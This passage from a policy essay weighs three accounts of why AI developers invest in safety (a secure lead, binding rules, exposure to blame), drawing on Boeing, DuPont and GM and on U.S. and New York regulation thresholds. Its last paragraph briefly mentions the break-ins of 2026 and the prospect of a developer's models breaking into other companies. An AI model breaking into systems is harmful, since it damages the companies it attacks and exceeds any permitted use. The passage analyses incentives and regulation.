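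A leader might not need a worldwide rule to get λ that low. If an American law made the few leading companies run the same three months of tests, the rivals outside it would be Chinese and open-weight developers, who have usually been at least four months behind. That lead may be just enough to absorb a three-month delay. The leaders would lose those three months only once if the rule delayed every release without slowing development. If it slowed development by a quarter, they would lose three months every year, and a four-month lead would be gone after 16 months.

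### What carries over from each view

The strongest part of the secure-lead view is its warning about close races. AI leaders have far less time than Boeing had, and more to lose. The DuPont and GM cases gave little support to the view's other claim, that a company with a comfortable lead will use its slack to improve safety. AI gives hardly any, because no developer has held such a lead for long. The closest test is the year that GPT-4 spent at the top, and OpenAI's record from that year is mixed. It tested the model for a long time before release but reportedly broke a promise of computing power for alignment research. Records of how long each developer tested each model would be much better evidence. The view would have much more support if testing times grew when a company pulled ahead and shrank when rivals caught up.

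The basic logic of the binding-rules view applies well to AI, and the leaders keep asking for a rule that slows everyone. Thezvi reports that Amodei has published a second essay on pacing, on what he thinks AI legislation needs. DuPont's profit motive applies poorly, and inspectors will find it harder to count training runs than tonnes of CFCs. Researchers could use the thresholds in the new laws to test the view, by comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue before and after New York's law takes effect. If only the larger developers started to test more, and kept doing so, the rule would probably be the reason. If developers instead trained models with just under 10^26 calculations, the rule would be affecting their paperwork more than their safety.

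The accountability view explains the quick responses to the break-ins of 2026, which had a victim and a known culprit. It gives much less reason to expect such responses to harm that is slow, anonymous, or larger than any company could pay for, and the worst AI accidents could be all three. GM recalled 1.5 million cars for a sticking accelerator while it neglected research on crashes. A similar contrast within one AI developer would suggest that exposure to blame, rather than concern about harm in general, was driving its safety work. For example, it might spend heavily to stop its models from breaking into other companies, but little on hazards with similar expected harm whose victims could never identify it.
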